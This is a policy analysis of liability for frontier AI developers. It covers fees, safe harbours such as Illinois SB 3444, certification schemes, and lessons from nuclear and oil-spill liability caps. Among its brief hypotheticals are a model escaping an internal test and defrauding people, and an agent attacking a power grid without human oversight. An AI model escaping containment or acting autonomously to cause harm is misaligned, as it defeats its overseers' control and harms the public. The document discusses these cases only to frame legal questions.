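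A state fee avoids that last problem but is open to political influence. Congress could pass such a fee more easily than most safety rules, because tax measures can go through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Companies could then lobby over the rate and the exemptions, as Faivre and Cen expect. Under Trout's programme, officials would also choose the experts, the questions and the estimates of harm. His safeguards deal with dishonest experts, but in the five-expert example an official could cut the fee by almost 90% by leaving out one honest expert.

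### When the price becomes a ban

Trout acknowledges in a footnote that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks. The indemnity would be worthless after human extinction, so the fee can be justified only by its effect on what developers do beforehand.

If a single training run had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, the expected harm would be $80bn, and the fee would have to be the same. Few if any developers could pay that, so the fee would amount to a ban. A fee of $1bn would correspond to a chance of one in 80 million, and it is hard to believe any survey could tell these two probabilities apart. For this risk, the government would in practice be deciding whether to allow the model at all, as a regulator does.

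### Rules before lawsuits

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, would make regulation the main way of governing frontier AI and have tort law fill the gaps until there are adequate rules. They point out that some companies cannot pay for the harm they cause, and that judges sometimes restrict liability for very large harms because they think it unfair. A victim whose bank details an AI system helped to steal may never learn that AI was involved. Cases can take years, and most settle before a court makes any new law. The three authors would still keep liability after regulation begins, partly because companies can capture a single agency more easily than many courts in different states.

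Weil thinks liability should be the main tool because it adjusts to the size of each risk without the government having to know the right precautions. Regulators, by contrast, would probably make some rules too strict and others too lax. He adds that if a rule's benefits clearly exceed its costs, developers who expect to be liable would very likely do what it requires anyway.

That last point does not hold for a developer that cannot pay. In the $500bn example, the $5bn company spends $9m a year on care and runs a 0.2% risk. A rule requiring $50m of known precautions, about half the ideal $99m, would cut the risk to 0.04% and the combined cost of care and expected harm from $1,009m a year to $246m. A regulator can therefore do a lot of good without finding the best rule. Weil's full plan, with $20bn of insurance, could do better still if near misses are common and insurers are well informed.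 Unlike a fixed rule, it would also reward new precautions.

The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Weil accepts safety rules if the statute makes clear that they do not displace lawsuits, and he names harms that liability cannot address. For example, if Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it, and OpenAI rushes to stay ahead and releases something dangerous, no court would plausibly hold Meta liable for the result.

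Ramakrishnan has come to favour more regulation as AI has advanced. In September 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that detailed rules might be premature, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now thinks they are emerging, and wants officials or independent experts to have legal power to check how developers investigate and reduce risks. He also argues that liability can make a company more reckless. A developer that has already caused more harm than it can pay for may "gamble for resurrection", taking new risks before the case ends because only a huge success could save it. Trout's indemnity would remove that temptation if the government paid the claims, but a rule would restrain the developer whether or not it was close to bankruptcy.

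*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes one possible version of such rules. They would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spent at least $100m on training in the past year. A federal regulator would set minimum safety standards, and government examiners would test models and inspect each company, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. In an emergency, officials could halt a model's development or use for 72 hours, and for longer if they went to court.

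ARI reports that the Trump administration already regularly blocks the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. Anthropic itself has asked for governments to have power over releases, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

ARI's plan would charge developers fees to pay for inspections, but the fees would not rise with the expected harm. They would go into a fund run by the regulator, so that any private inspectors the government later accredited would not depend directly on the companies they examined. Passing every inspection would not make a developer immune from lawsuits under state law.

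## The case for shielding developers that meet safety rules

ARI would keep lawsuits alongside its safety rules. Others would exempt developers that follow set safety practices from paying for certain kinds of harm. Lawyers call this protection a safe harbour or a liability shield. It effectively caps liability at zero for the events it covers. Neither of the two shields described here comes with insurance or a fund for victims.

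### What SB 3444 would have done

Illinois senator Bill Cunningham filed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, better known as SB 3444, in February 2026. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations or more than $100m of computing, and would protect their developers from liability for "critical harms".

A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1bn of property damage, caused in one of two ways. Either the model helps to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. An agent's unsupervised attack on a power grid would qualify if it did that much harm, but a cyberattack directed by a human hacker probably would not.

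The developer would lose the shield if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness roughly means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, which is much worse than carelessness. A careful developer already owes nothing under negligence law, so the shield would mainly help developers that were careless but not reckless. It would also block products liability claims.

To qualify under the bill, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report on its risk assessments at release. The protocol needs only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing, risk thresholds and security, and the developer may redact trade secrets. The bill sets no minimum standard for any of these and requires no outside check, so a developer could qualify by following a weak protocol. A developer could skip both documents for a new model if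 it did not reasonably foresee that the model would differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models, though the models would not have to pass the tests.

The $1bn threshold can give a developer a reason to let damage grow, because the shield applies only to severe damage. Suppose a careless developer's agent is on course to do $2bn of damage, and an emergency shutdown would hold the loss to $900m. The developer would owe nothing for the larger loss but could owe $900m for the smaller one. Under an ordinary cap, limiting the damage never increases what a company owes.

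### OpenAI, Anthropic and the law Illinois passed

In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, Munis (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI said the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require safety and child-protection plans and make developers liable for certain harms to children. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies doing highly dangerous things usually cannot escape liability by pointing to their state of mind.

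Anthropic accepts some links between safety practice and liability. Its 2024 proposal for California also made liability depend on a developer's safety plan. But a court would have judged whether that plan was good enough, whereas SB 3444 would largely let the developer set its own standard.

In May, OpenAI withdrew its support for the shield. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the safe harbour, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). She said OpenAI had backed the bill as a step towards consistent national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the shield for an endorsement. Her explanation is hard to reconcile with the text of SB 3444, which does not require developers to publish anything. The protocol and the report are only conditions for getting the shield, so without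 it almost nothing would be left of the bill.

The Senate extended the bill's deadline three times, and on May 22 it sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee without a recorded vote, according to the official history, *SB3444* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). Five days later the House passed SB 315, according to *Illinois Legislature passes historic AI bill that would require third-party safety audits* (Perlo, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed that bill. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 (Dougherty, 2026, Capitol News Illinois).

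SB 315 requires safety disclosure instead of offering immunity in return for it. According to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, from 2028 developers with more than $500m in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if lives are at immediate risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. These penalties are tiny compared with a $1bn disaster, but the state can collect them before any disaster happens.

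The Act's safe harbour only lets a developer follow an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's, provided the federal standard requires audits at least as rigorous. Victims cannot sue under the Act itself, so they would still rely on older torts such as negligence.

### Ball's private certifiers

Ball (2025) proposes a more careful version of the trade in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license private organisations to write safety standards and certify developers against them. Developers that chose to join would face annual audits and, while certified, would be immune from tort suits over harm caused by other people's misuse of their models.

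Ball's shield is narrower than SB 3444's in most ways. A developer would lose it by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or by failing to meet its certifier's standards. It would remain liable for harm from its own use of its models, for example if a model escaped from an internal test and defrauded people. Ball's shield would therefore not cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and SB 3444's would cover it only if the damage reached the bill's thresholds.

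Competition between certifiers is meant to keep costs down and encourage new ways of testing models, but it could also lead developers to pick the most lenient certifier. As a safeguard, Ball proposes that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove the protection of every developer it had certified. A careful company would then have a reason to avoid a lax certifier, because it could lose its own immunity after a disaster caused by a rival with the same certifier.

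The penalty may be too severe to use. If one certifier covered most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose companies that had done nothing wrong to liability, so the commission might hesitate. The statute would also have to state whether revocation reopened claims over the disaster that prompted it, because the victims would gain nothing if it did not.

### Why protect developers from lawsuits?

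Ball argues that courts are badly suited to setting safety standards for AI development. Juries have no special knowledge of the subject and sometimes award very different sums for similar harms. The few precedents that courts set would depend on which accidents happened to reach trial. Hindsight can also make a missed precaution look obvious. Ball fears that a single bad ruling could set the American industry back in its competition with China.

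Ball also compares AI to other technologies that support much of the economy. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and nobody would sue a power company because a criminal used electricity. These industries are heavily regulated, but they are not liable for their customers' crimes. Under negligence law, courts consider whether a harm was reasonably foreseeable, and he thinks this test does not work for a technology that could help with almost anything a person can do.

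The comparison with electricity has limits. Ball's own list of safety tasks for frontier developers includes monitoring for illicit requests and making models harder to trick, and a power company can do neither for electricity. The objection that developers cannot foresee misuse is also weaker for catastrophes than for everyday misuse. Developers already test whether their models can help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a court could ask whether a company knew that its safeguards against a particular danger did not work. SB 3444 would have granted developers immunity for some of the dangers they are best able to foresee.

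Ball's stronger argument is that injured people tend to sue the company with the most money, even if another was more at fault. His example is Manus, an AI agent that the Chinese startup Monica AI built using models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business misused Manus, Anthropic would be the easiest target for an American plaintiff, even though it did not design the agent. A rule dividing damages by fault would address this problem more directly than immunity, but victims would not be fully compensated when the company most at fault could not pay.

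A shield gives investors certainty, and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, might gain the most. Ball expects that any liability rule would in practice amount to strict liability for these developers, because a company that keeps its model on its own servers can always take more precautions than they can. A cap with compulsory insurance would also give investors a known maximum loss, and would leave some money for victims.

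### Care beyond the rule

The case for a shield is strongest when the standard it enforces achieves more than liability would. In the earlier example of a $500bn catastrophe, the rule requiring $50m of care a year met that test for the $5bn company. But if joining is optional, that company has little reason to join. Suppose customer misuse would cause the catastrophe, so Ball's shield covers it, and an uncertified developer faces strict liability without insurance.

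| Developer | Expected yearly cost if uncertified | Joins? | Care without the scheme | Care with the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5bn of assets | $19m | No | $9m | $9m |
| $100bn of assets | $88m | Yes | $44m | $50m |
| Able to pay $500bn | $199m | Yes | $99m | $50m |

The $5bn company would be paying $50m to avoid a cost of $19m, so it would join only if the certificate brought in at least $31m a year in extra profit. Ball expects certification to help developers win corporate customers, so some might join for that reason. The richest company would join and halve its spending on care, which would nearly double the chance of catastrophe, from 0.02% to 0.039%. The scheme improves safety only for developers with about $33bn to $130bn.

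Making the standard compulsory would cover the $5bn company, but the government would then no longer need to offer immunity in return for cooperation. It also no longer needs to offer immunity for disclosure, now that SB 315 and similar laws in California and New York require large developers to publish much of what SB 3444 would have rewarded them for publishing.

A certified developer also gains nothing from exceeding the standard. In the example, a shielded company already spending $50m on care could prevent about $3.8m of expected harm a year by spending another $1m, but it would keep none of that benefit. This matters most when a developer discovers a danger that the standard does not yet cover. Ball's private certifiers could probably update their rules faster than a legislature, but they would still learn of many new dangers later than the developer. Exceptions for recklessness would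 leave a company liable if it knew of the danger and ignored it, but not if it chose not to look.

Shielding developers would also reduce compensation for victims. Victims of a covered disaster could still sue whoever misused the model, but a terrorist is unlikely to have $1bn to pay them. SB 3444 protects only developers, so victims of a rogue agent might sue the business that deployed it, which usually knows less about the model. OpenAI's standard terms would let that business recover no more than a year's fees. Ball notes that only about half the money from tort cases reaches victims, while a federal programme for people injured by vaccines delivers about 85%. This supports replacing lawsuits with a compensation fund, but his scheme does not include one.

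Ball offers two ways to weaken the shield. It could apply only to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500m, which is close to the reverse of SB 3444. Or certification could create a rebuttable presumption, so a court would assume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The presumption seems better because a careful company would gain some protection from being judged in hindsight, and a company that concealed a danger outside the standard could still lose in court. Ball warns that some developers might then not join.

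### Liability in OpenAI's federal blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, proposes a national law based on the state laws. Its one sentence on liability calls for accountability for severe harms and rejects "blanket safe harbors". The word "blanket" leaves room for a partial shield. Khan (2026), in a commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls the sentence a stance rather than a standard, because it leaves open who could sue, what care the law would require, and whether following the rules would give immunity or only count as evidence of care.

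Those details matter more under OpenAI's plan than they would under a stricter one. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block their release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. Liability would then be one of the few serious consequences for a company that ignored a warning, and Khan points out that liability could not undo a catastrophe. In July, OpenAI's global affairs chief argued for federal testing on similar grounds, favouring preventing harm over relying mainly on accountability afterwards (Lehane 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*).

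The blueprint would also have Congress override state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks". American tort law is mostly state law, and the blueprint does not specify whether the override would reach it. If it did, and Congress created no federal right to sue, developers would be shielded from liability for those risks without having to meet any standard to qualify. Khan warns of a related gap if Congress removes the state rules before the federal ones are ready.

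Congress has not settled either question. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that combined a duty of care, federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on testing and company liability, according to *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026).

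## What the nuclear liability cap has done

Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act, the American nuclear law on which Trout modelled his scheme for AI, has capped what reactor operators owe for an accident. The record is good evidence about how insurance under a cap works and what it costs. But no American accident has come close to the cap, so the record is only indirect evidence about how a cap changes the chance of a disaster.

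### Why Congress passed the Act

In 1954 Congress let private companies possess and use nuclear fuel in large amounts. Utilities hesitated, because a bad accident could cost far more than they could insure. Insurers formed a pool that offered $60m of cover, four times as much as they had ever offered any other American industry, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. Utilities and their suppliers told Congress they would probably stay out of the business unless the law limited their liability.

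The 1957 Act limited liability for one accident to $560m, about $5bn in 2019 prices. Insurers would pay the first $60m and the federal government the other $500m. Congress meant the Act as a ten-year measure to help a new industry, but has renewed it repeatedly. The 2021 draft recommended ten more years, and in 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065.

Insurers had their own reason to want a limit, since without one they might have to pay under several companies' policies for the same accident. American law deals with this by making the operator's cover pay whatever any company owes for an accident, though victims may still sue others, such as the reactor's designer or a maintenance contractor. The effect is much the same as making the operator exclusively liable.

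Since 1966, operators have also had to waive most of their legal defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a release of radiation that the NRC judges to have had severe effects outside the plant. Victims must then prove their loss and its cause, but not negligence, so the rule amounts to strict liability for the worst accidents only.

### Who would pay today

Private insurance now pays the first $500m of damage from an accident at a plant site, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the rest equally, through retrospective premiums of up to about $158m per reactor, or about $15bn altogether. If that is not enough, they pay a surcharge of up to 5%, which brings the total, including the insurance, to about $16.3bn. The operators owe nothing beyond that. Congress has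 promised to consider further help, but the Act does not specify where the money would come from, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

The table applies these rules to accidents of different sizes, assuming that the operator at fault owns one reactor.

| Damage to the public | Private insurance | All reactor owners together | Share of the owner at fault | Left for Congress or the victims |
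|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300m | $300m | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| $2bn | $500m | $1.5bn | $16m | nothing |
| $10bn | $500m | $9.5bn | $100m | nothing |
| $50bn | $500m | $15.8bn | $166m | $33.7bn |
| $200bn | $500m | $15.8bn | $166m | $183.7bn |

If the owner at fault has only one reactor, it never pays much more than 1% of the damage, and its share falls once the loss passes the cap. A company with twenty reactors would pay about a fifth of the layer that all reactor owners fund together. Owners pay at most $24.7m a year per reactor, so collecting the full amount would take almost seven years.

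The American fund is still the largest in the world. In 2019 it was bigger than the non-government funds of the next ten countries combined. France, with 56 reactors, had about $0.8bn, and China had $48m.

The size of the fund depends on how many reactors take part, not on how much damage one could do. Each reactor that leaves the scheme reduces the cap by about $166m, and the number of operating reactors fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020. Small reactors at the same plant can also count as one, so a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would owe at most $166m after an accident at another plant, instead of nearly $1bn.

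### Three Mile Island

The most serious accident at an American nuclear power plant happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when equipment failures and workers' mistakes caused a reactor to partially melt down. Very little radiation escaped. The governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, and insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours. They advanced money for living expenses, and some families later returned what they had not spent. The insurers also paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

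The lawsuits lasted until 2003. The insurers paid about $71m, of which $42m was compensation and $29m was legal and other expenses. The total was about half of the private cover available at the time, so other reactor owners paid nothing.

As Congress intended, the Act got money to these victims quickly and without a fight over blame. But the accident did little harm outside the plant, and claims never reached the shared layer or the cap. The damage to the plant itself was far greater, and the clean-up took about twelve years and cost about $973m, nearly fourteen times what the insurers paid.

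### What the premium measures

A single-reactor plant paid an average of about $1.1m for its $500m policy in 2025, or 0.22% of the cover. If insurers charge enough to cover their expected payouts, they must put the chance of a full loss at no more than about 1 in 450 a year.

The true chance is probably much lower, because the premium also pays for smaller claims and running costs. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the pool that sells the policies, also puts about 75% of each premium into a reserve for claims. After ten years it returns what the industry's claims have not used. In 2018 it returned 92% of the money reserved in 2008.

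Reactor owners bear some of the private layer's risk themselves through this reserve. The premiums that ANI reserved from 2009 to 2017 totaled about $640m, while the policy limit in 2017 was $450m. Unless other claims had already used up much of the reserve, it could have paid one policy's full limit, and reactor owners across the country would have borne the cost through smaller refunds. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that serves the nuclear industry, also carried 27% of the liability under ANI's policies in 2019.

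Too few accidents have happened for ANI to calculate premiums from past claims, so its underwriters rely on judgment. They consider the reactor's size, type, containment and operating record, and the people and property nearby. Size and location usually matter most, but ANI adds a charge for a poor record and gives a credit for a good one. This gives owners some reason to be careful, but not a strong one, since even a record bad enough to double the average premium would cost the owner only another $1.1m a year.

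Premiums do not respond much to news about very large accidents either, as one would expect when an insurer can lose at most $500m. They rose only modestly after Three Mile Island and did not change after the Fukushima disaster of 2011.

Long experience has not made insurers willing to risk much more. The $60m of cover they originally offered was worth $546m in 2019 prices, more than the $450m they offered in 2019. Some 60 sites operating for about 45 years without a full loss would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a yearly chance of full loss above about 1 in 900 at any one site. That record is almost no help in judging the risk of an accident expected once in a million years.

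### What the shared layer does for safety

Operators pay the same into the shared layer for every reactor, however dangerous it is. In 2019 they paid $30,000 a year per reactor towards the layer's running costs and possible defaults, and after an accident they would owe an equal amount for each reactor.

If a reactor has a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing $10bn of damage, a precaution that halves that chance is worth $500,000 a year to society but reduces the owner's expected payments through the shared layer by only $5,000. The owner would save just as much if someone else's reactor became safer by the same amount.

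The incentive is much better for knowledge that helps everyone. If all 95 plants learned from one plant's experience how to halve this risk, each owner would save $475,000 a year. Neutron Economy (2013), a pro-nuclear blog, argues that the shared layer rewards operators for exchanging technical information that they would otherwise guard as trade secrets. The arithmetic supports this, although owners would also have other reasons to share, since any serious accident could turn the public against nuclear power.

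The owner's strongest financial reason to take care is probably the risk of losing the plant. If the accident would also destroy a plant worth $5bn, the same precaution saves its owner $250,000 a year before insurance, fifty times what it saves through the shared layer. The cap on liability to the public does not affect this loss.

### How large is the hidden subsidy?

The cap benefits operators by saving them the cost of covering losses above it. Some defenders of the Act deny that this is a subsidy, because the government has never had to pay for an accident above the limit. The economist Anthony Heyes replied in the magazine Regulation (2002) that if the government paid for his car insurance, it would be helping him whether or not he crashed. Estimates of the expected saving differ enormously.

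*Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990) estimated the subsidy at $60m a year per reactor before 1982, and at $22m after Congress raised the limit in 1988. Dubin and Rothwell fitted a curve to the premium for the first $160m of cover and the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They used the curve to estimate the chance of losses of every size, and so what full cover would cost. In a comment on the paper, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that it had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. That would reduce the $22m to between $2.2m and $5.5m.

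Other methods give lower figures. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated $317,000 to $403,000 in 1975 (in 2001 dollars) from the premiums of the time, according to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008) used engineering studies of how reactors fail instead of premiums and estimated about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant.

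The published figures don't produce the $600,000 estimate. The Congressional Budget Office describes a $500bn accident that happens three times in 100 million years, which averages $15,000 a year. Either the estimate includes other accidents that the text leaves out, or one of the numbers is wrong.

Operators' own risk studies, which Arceneaux and colleagues collected for eight reactors, also point to a small subsidy. The worst accident in each study would cost between $6bn and $57bn outside the plant, and in four of the eight the cost would exceed today's cap. The most expensive is at Fermi 2 in Michigan, where the estimated chance of that accident is about 1 in 140,000 a year. About $40bn of the loss would be above the cap, so the subsidy from this one accident is about $290,000 a year. Including less severe accidents would raise the figure somewhat.

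The estimates differ mainly because each method relies on a guess about the chance of losses that nobody has observed. Suppose losses above $500m follow the Pareto distribution from the earlier discussion of insolvency. Taken alone, the premium is consistent with a 1-in-10,000 chance of such a loss each year and an exponent a of 2, which make the expected loss above a $16.3bn cap about $1,500 a year. It is also consistent with a 1-in-450 chance, the highest it allows, and an a of 1.2, which make the expected loss above the cap about $2.8m a year, some 1,800 times as much.

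Heyes came to distrust his own estimate for this reason. Inferring the odds of an accident from premiums makes sense if insurers know those odds and economists do not, but he thought nobody knew them, a problem he called "symmetric ignorance". He thought the true subsidy might well be ten times his figure. Engineering studies at least use information about the reactors, but they can miss whole types of failure, which may account for most of the subsidy.

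Geoffrey Rothwell, who co-wrote the first estimate, later concluded that the Act had not directly subsidised the industry, because no accident had required federal payments, and that it protected the public better than ordinary liability would. Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"* quotes his conclusion and explains that an ordinary company in a dangerous business never has to pay more than it has, because it can go bankrupt.

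His argument is much stronger for compensation than for deterrence. If a utility worth $5bn, with one reactor and a $500m insurance policy, caused $50bn of damage, victims could collect at most about $5.5bn under ordinary law. Under the Act, they would collect $16.3bn, but the utility's own payment toward claims would fall from $5bn to $166m. For a utility worth $20bn, the Act would reduce both the victims' compensation and the utility's payment.

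### Where safety came from

If liability does so little to make operators careful, safety depends mainly on the regulator. Heyes doubts that regulation alone is enough, because operators always have some discretion. In a Canadian lawsuit over the country's nuclear cap, the economist Ralph Winter testified that an internal memo from the operator Ontario Hydro supported this view. The memo showed that the company had looked for cheaper alternatives to spending more on safety. Winter concluded that the cap made accidents more likely, but said nobody could tell by how much.

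After Fukushima, regulation did more than insurance premiums to change safety measures at American reactors. Liability premiums stayed the same, but the NRC could require changes because every operator needs its licence. Nineteen American reactors had the same type of containment as those at Fukushima, and the NRC ordered these and reactors with a related design to fit vents that would work during a severe accident. It also required instruments to monitor the water in spent fuel pools, and accepted an industry plan to keep extra backup equipment at every plant and at two national centres. In 2019 it made several of these orders permanent rules.

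Insurers and the industry's own organisations also worked on safety. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) has engineers and takes each reactor's record into account, but its budget for safety work is limited. In 2017 it had about $27m left from premiums after setting aside the reserve, which had to cover administration, state taxes, brokers and profit as well as engineering. Income from investing the reserve also helped cover these expenses.

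NEIL has more at stake because it insures the plants themselves. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began to require insurance for cleaning up a damaged site. The minimum is now $1.06bn per site, more than twice the liability policy. NEIL is the only company that provides this insurance, so an insurer that the operators own would pay the claims.

Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after Three Mile Island. It sends teams of experienced staff to inspect members' plants and reports the results to their executives. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the utilities' mutual insurer, has used INPO's ratings in setting premiums. An operator with a poor rating therefore faces pressure from its peers and its insurer even without an accident or a lawsuit.

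The United States has had no nuclear accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979. Stricter regulation, INPO and the clean-up insurance all followed that accident, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The cap stayed in place throughout, so it did not prevent safety from improving. But most of the pressure to improve safety came from arrangements that the cap did not create, and the cap does not apply to damage to the plant, the biggest loss that NEIL covers.

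### Fukushima and unlimited liability

Japanese law, by comparison, set no limit on a nuclear operator's liability. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Dai-ichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Damage to the public has exceeded $90bn, according to the Congressional Research Service. Arceneaux and colleagues cite a total above $200bn, which includes costs such as replacement electricity and harm to Japan's reputation.

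The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for an accident like Fukushima at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8bn, because the shared layer would apply to each reactor. That is about half of the damage to the public at Fukushima. The victims would have to ask Congress for the rest.

Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which operated the Fukushima plant, could not pay for the damage from the 2011 accident. Japan required only about $1.1bn of cover, so the state created an institution to speed up payments, funded by contributions from the other nuclear utilities and ¥5tn (about $60bn) of government bonds. In return for help, TEPCO agreed to cut costs, cooperate with an investigation and set no upper limit on compensation. Earth Track, a research group that criticises energy subsidies, values the support from the government's loan alone at $3.6bn to $8bn a year.

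Victims in Japan had a clear right to full compensation, which Americans would not have for damage above the cap. But under either system, someone other than the operator had to provide much of the money. Unlimited liability could deter TEPCO only up to what the company had to lose, and TEPCO may have expected a rescue.

The failures before the Fukushima disaster suggest that the quality of regulation mattered more than unlimited liability, though one accident cannot show that unlimited liability fails to make operators careful. Japanese rules did not require operators to plan for a complete loss of power, and apparently gave no guidance on tsunamis. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that Japan's system encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable facts while formally complying with the rules.

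### How AI differs

Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI among the four industries they studied. They suggest a cap could encourage developers to adopt strict safety standards, but add that limiting liability does not limit the harm. AI lacks several features that made the nuclear cap workable.

A reactor holds a known amount of fuel in a fixed place, so engineers can estimate how much radiation might escape and identify who lives downwind. Their estimates of worst-case damage still range from $6bn to $500bn, depending on the plant and the method. Nobody can list in the same way what a general-purpose AI model might damage, and the next version may be able to do much more.

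A reactor accident also usually ruins the reactor, so the owner has a strong reason to be careful even if it owes victims little. A developer whose model helps someone attack a power grid may lose customers, and the government may stop it from selling the model, but it keeps its data centres, its staff and the model itself. A cap would therefore remove a larger part of a developer's incentive to be careful than of a nuclear operator's.

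The shared layer would also work differently for AI. Collecting $15bn costs each of 95 reactors about $158m, but would cost each of five developers $3bn. The developer at fault would pay a fifth of the layer rather than 1%, which is a much better incentive to prevent accidents. However, the other four would have to pay the remaining $12bn, and AI losses are more likely to occur in many places at once. Reactors of the same design can share a flaw, but an earthquake or a worker's mistake normally affects only one site, which gives the regulator time to order changes at the others.

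The largest difference between nuclear power and AI is the regulator. The NRC licenses every plant, publishes its rules and can order a whole class of reactors to install new equipment. The federal blocks on AI releases that ARI describes follow no published criteria. A law that copied the nuclear cap before creating a similar regulator for AI would weaken developers' liability without the inspections and binding rules that put most of the pressure on nuclear operators.

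## What oil spill caps and funds have done

American oil spill law also caps liability, but a polluter can lose its cap through serious enough misconduct, and an industry-financed fund pays some of what the polluter does not. The law was applied to the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, which caused damage far above the cap.

### The Oil Pollution Act

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. The Act makes a "responsible party", such as the owner of a ship or the company leasing an offshore well, strictly liable for the clean-up and for specified kinds of harm, including lost profits, damaged property and injury to wildlife and habitats. The only defences are acts of God, acts of war and the conduct of certain third parties. The Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues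 Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill* notes that naming the responsible party in advance can simplify compensation.

The caps vary with the source of the oil. The table gives the amounts in the U.S. Code, which don't include later increases for inflation.

| Source of the spill | Cap in the statute | Does the cap include clean-up? | Proof of ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large single-hull tanker | $3,000 a ton, at least $22m | Usually | The full cap |
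| Large double-hull tanker | $1,900 a ton, at least $16m | Usually | The full cap |
| Offshore well | $75m | No, clean-up is unlimited | $35m to $150m |
| Onshore facility or pipeline | $350m | Yes | None |

Companies can prove their ability to pay with insurance or with their own accounts. For offshore wells in federal waters, the amount they must show they can pay depends on the largest spill the well could cause, but the top category starts at 105,000 barrels, less than a twentieth of what Deepwater Horizon released.

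Officials were supposed to raise the caps with inflation every three years, but they did not raise the offshore cap for more than two decades, until the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM, 2014) set it at $133.65m. The Congressional Research Service calculated that it should have been about $125m in 2011, so at the time of the blowout it was worth roughly 40% less than Congress had intended. BOEM (2023) later raised it to $167.8m, the highest level allowed without new legislation. The Coast Guard's *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Limits* describes such increases for ships as necessary to preserve the Act's deterrent effect, but they only maintain the real value that Congress originally set.

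The tanker caps were low from the start. In 2011 a single-hull ship the size of the Exxon Valdez would have had a cap of $304m, about 6% of the roughly $5bn that the 1989 spill cost in clean-up and environmental damage at 2011 prices. A double hull would have reduced the cap to $190m. The lower cap gives owners a reason to choose the safer design, but it also leaves them with less to lose from careless navigation.

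### How a company loses its cap

A company loses the cap if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety, construction or operating rule caused the spill, whether the company, an employee or a contractor was responsible. It can also lose the cap after the accident by failing to report the spill or cooperate with the clean-up.

Suppose an offshore well has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10bn of damage on top of the clean-up, and its operator could pay for all of it. Full liability would cost the operator an average of $10m a year, and a $167.8m cap that always applied would cut that to about $168,000. If the operator always lost the cap when it broke a safety rule, it would save about $9.8m a year by complying, so it would follow any set of rules that cost less than that. Once it complied, an extra precaution that halved the remaining risk would save it only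 $84,000 a year, while preventing an average of $5m a year in damage to others.

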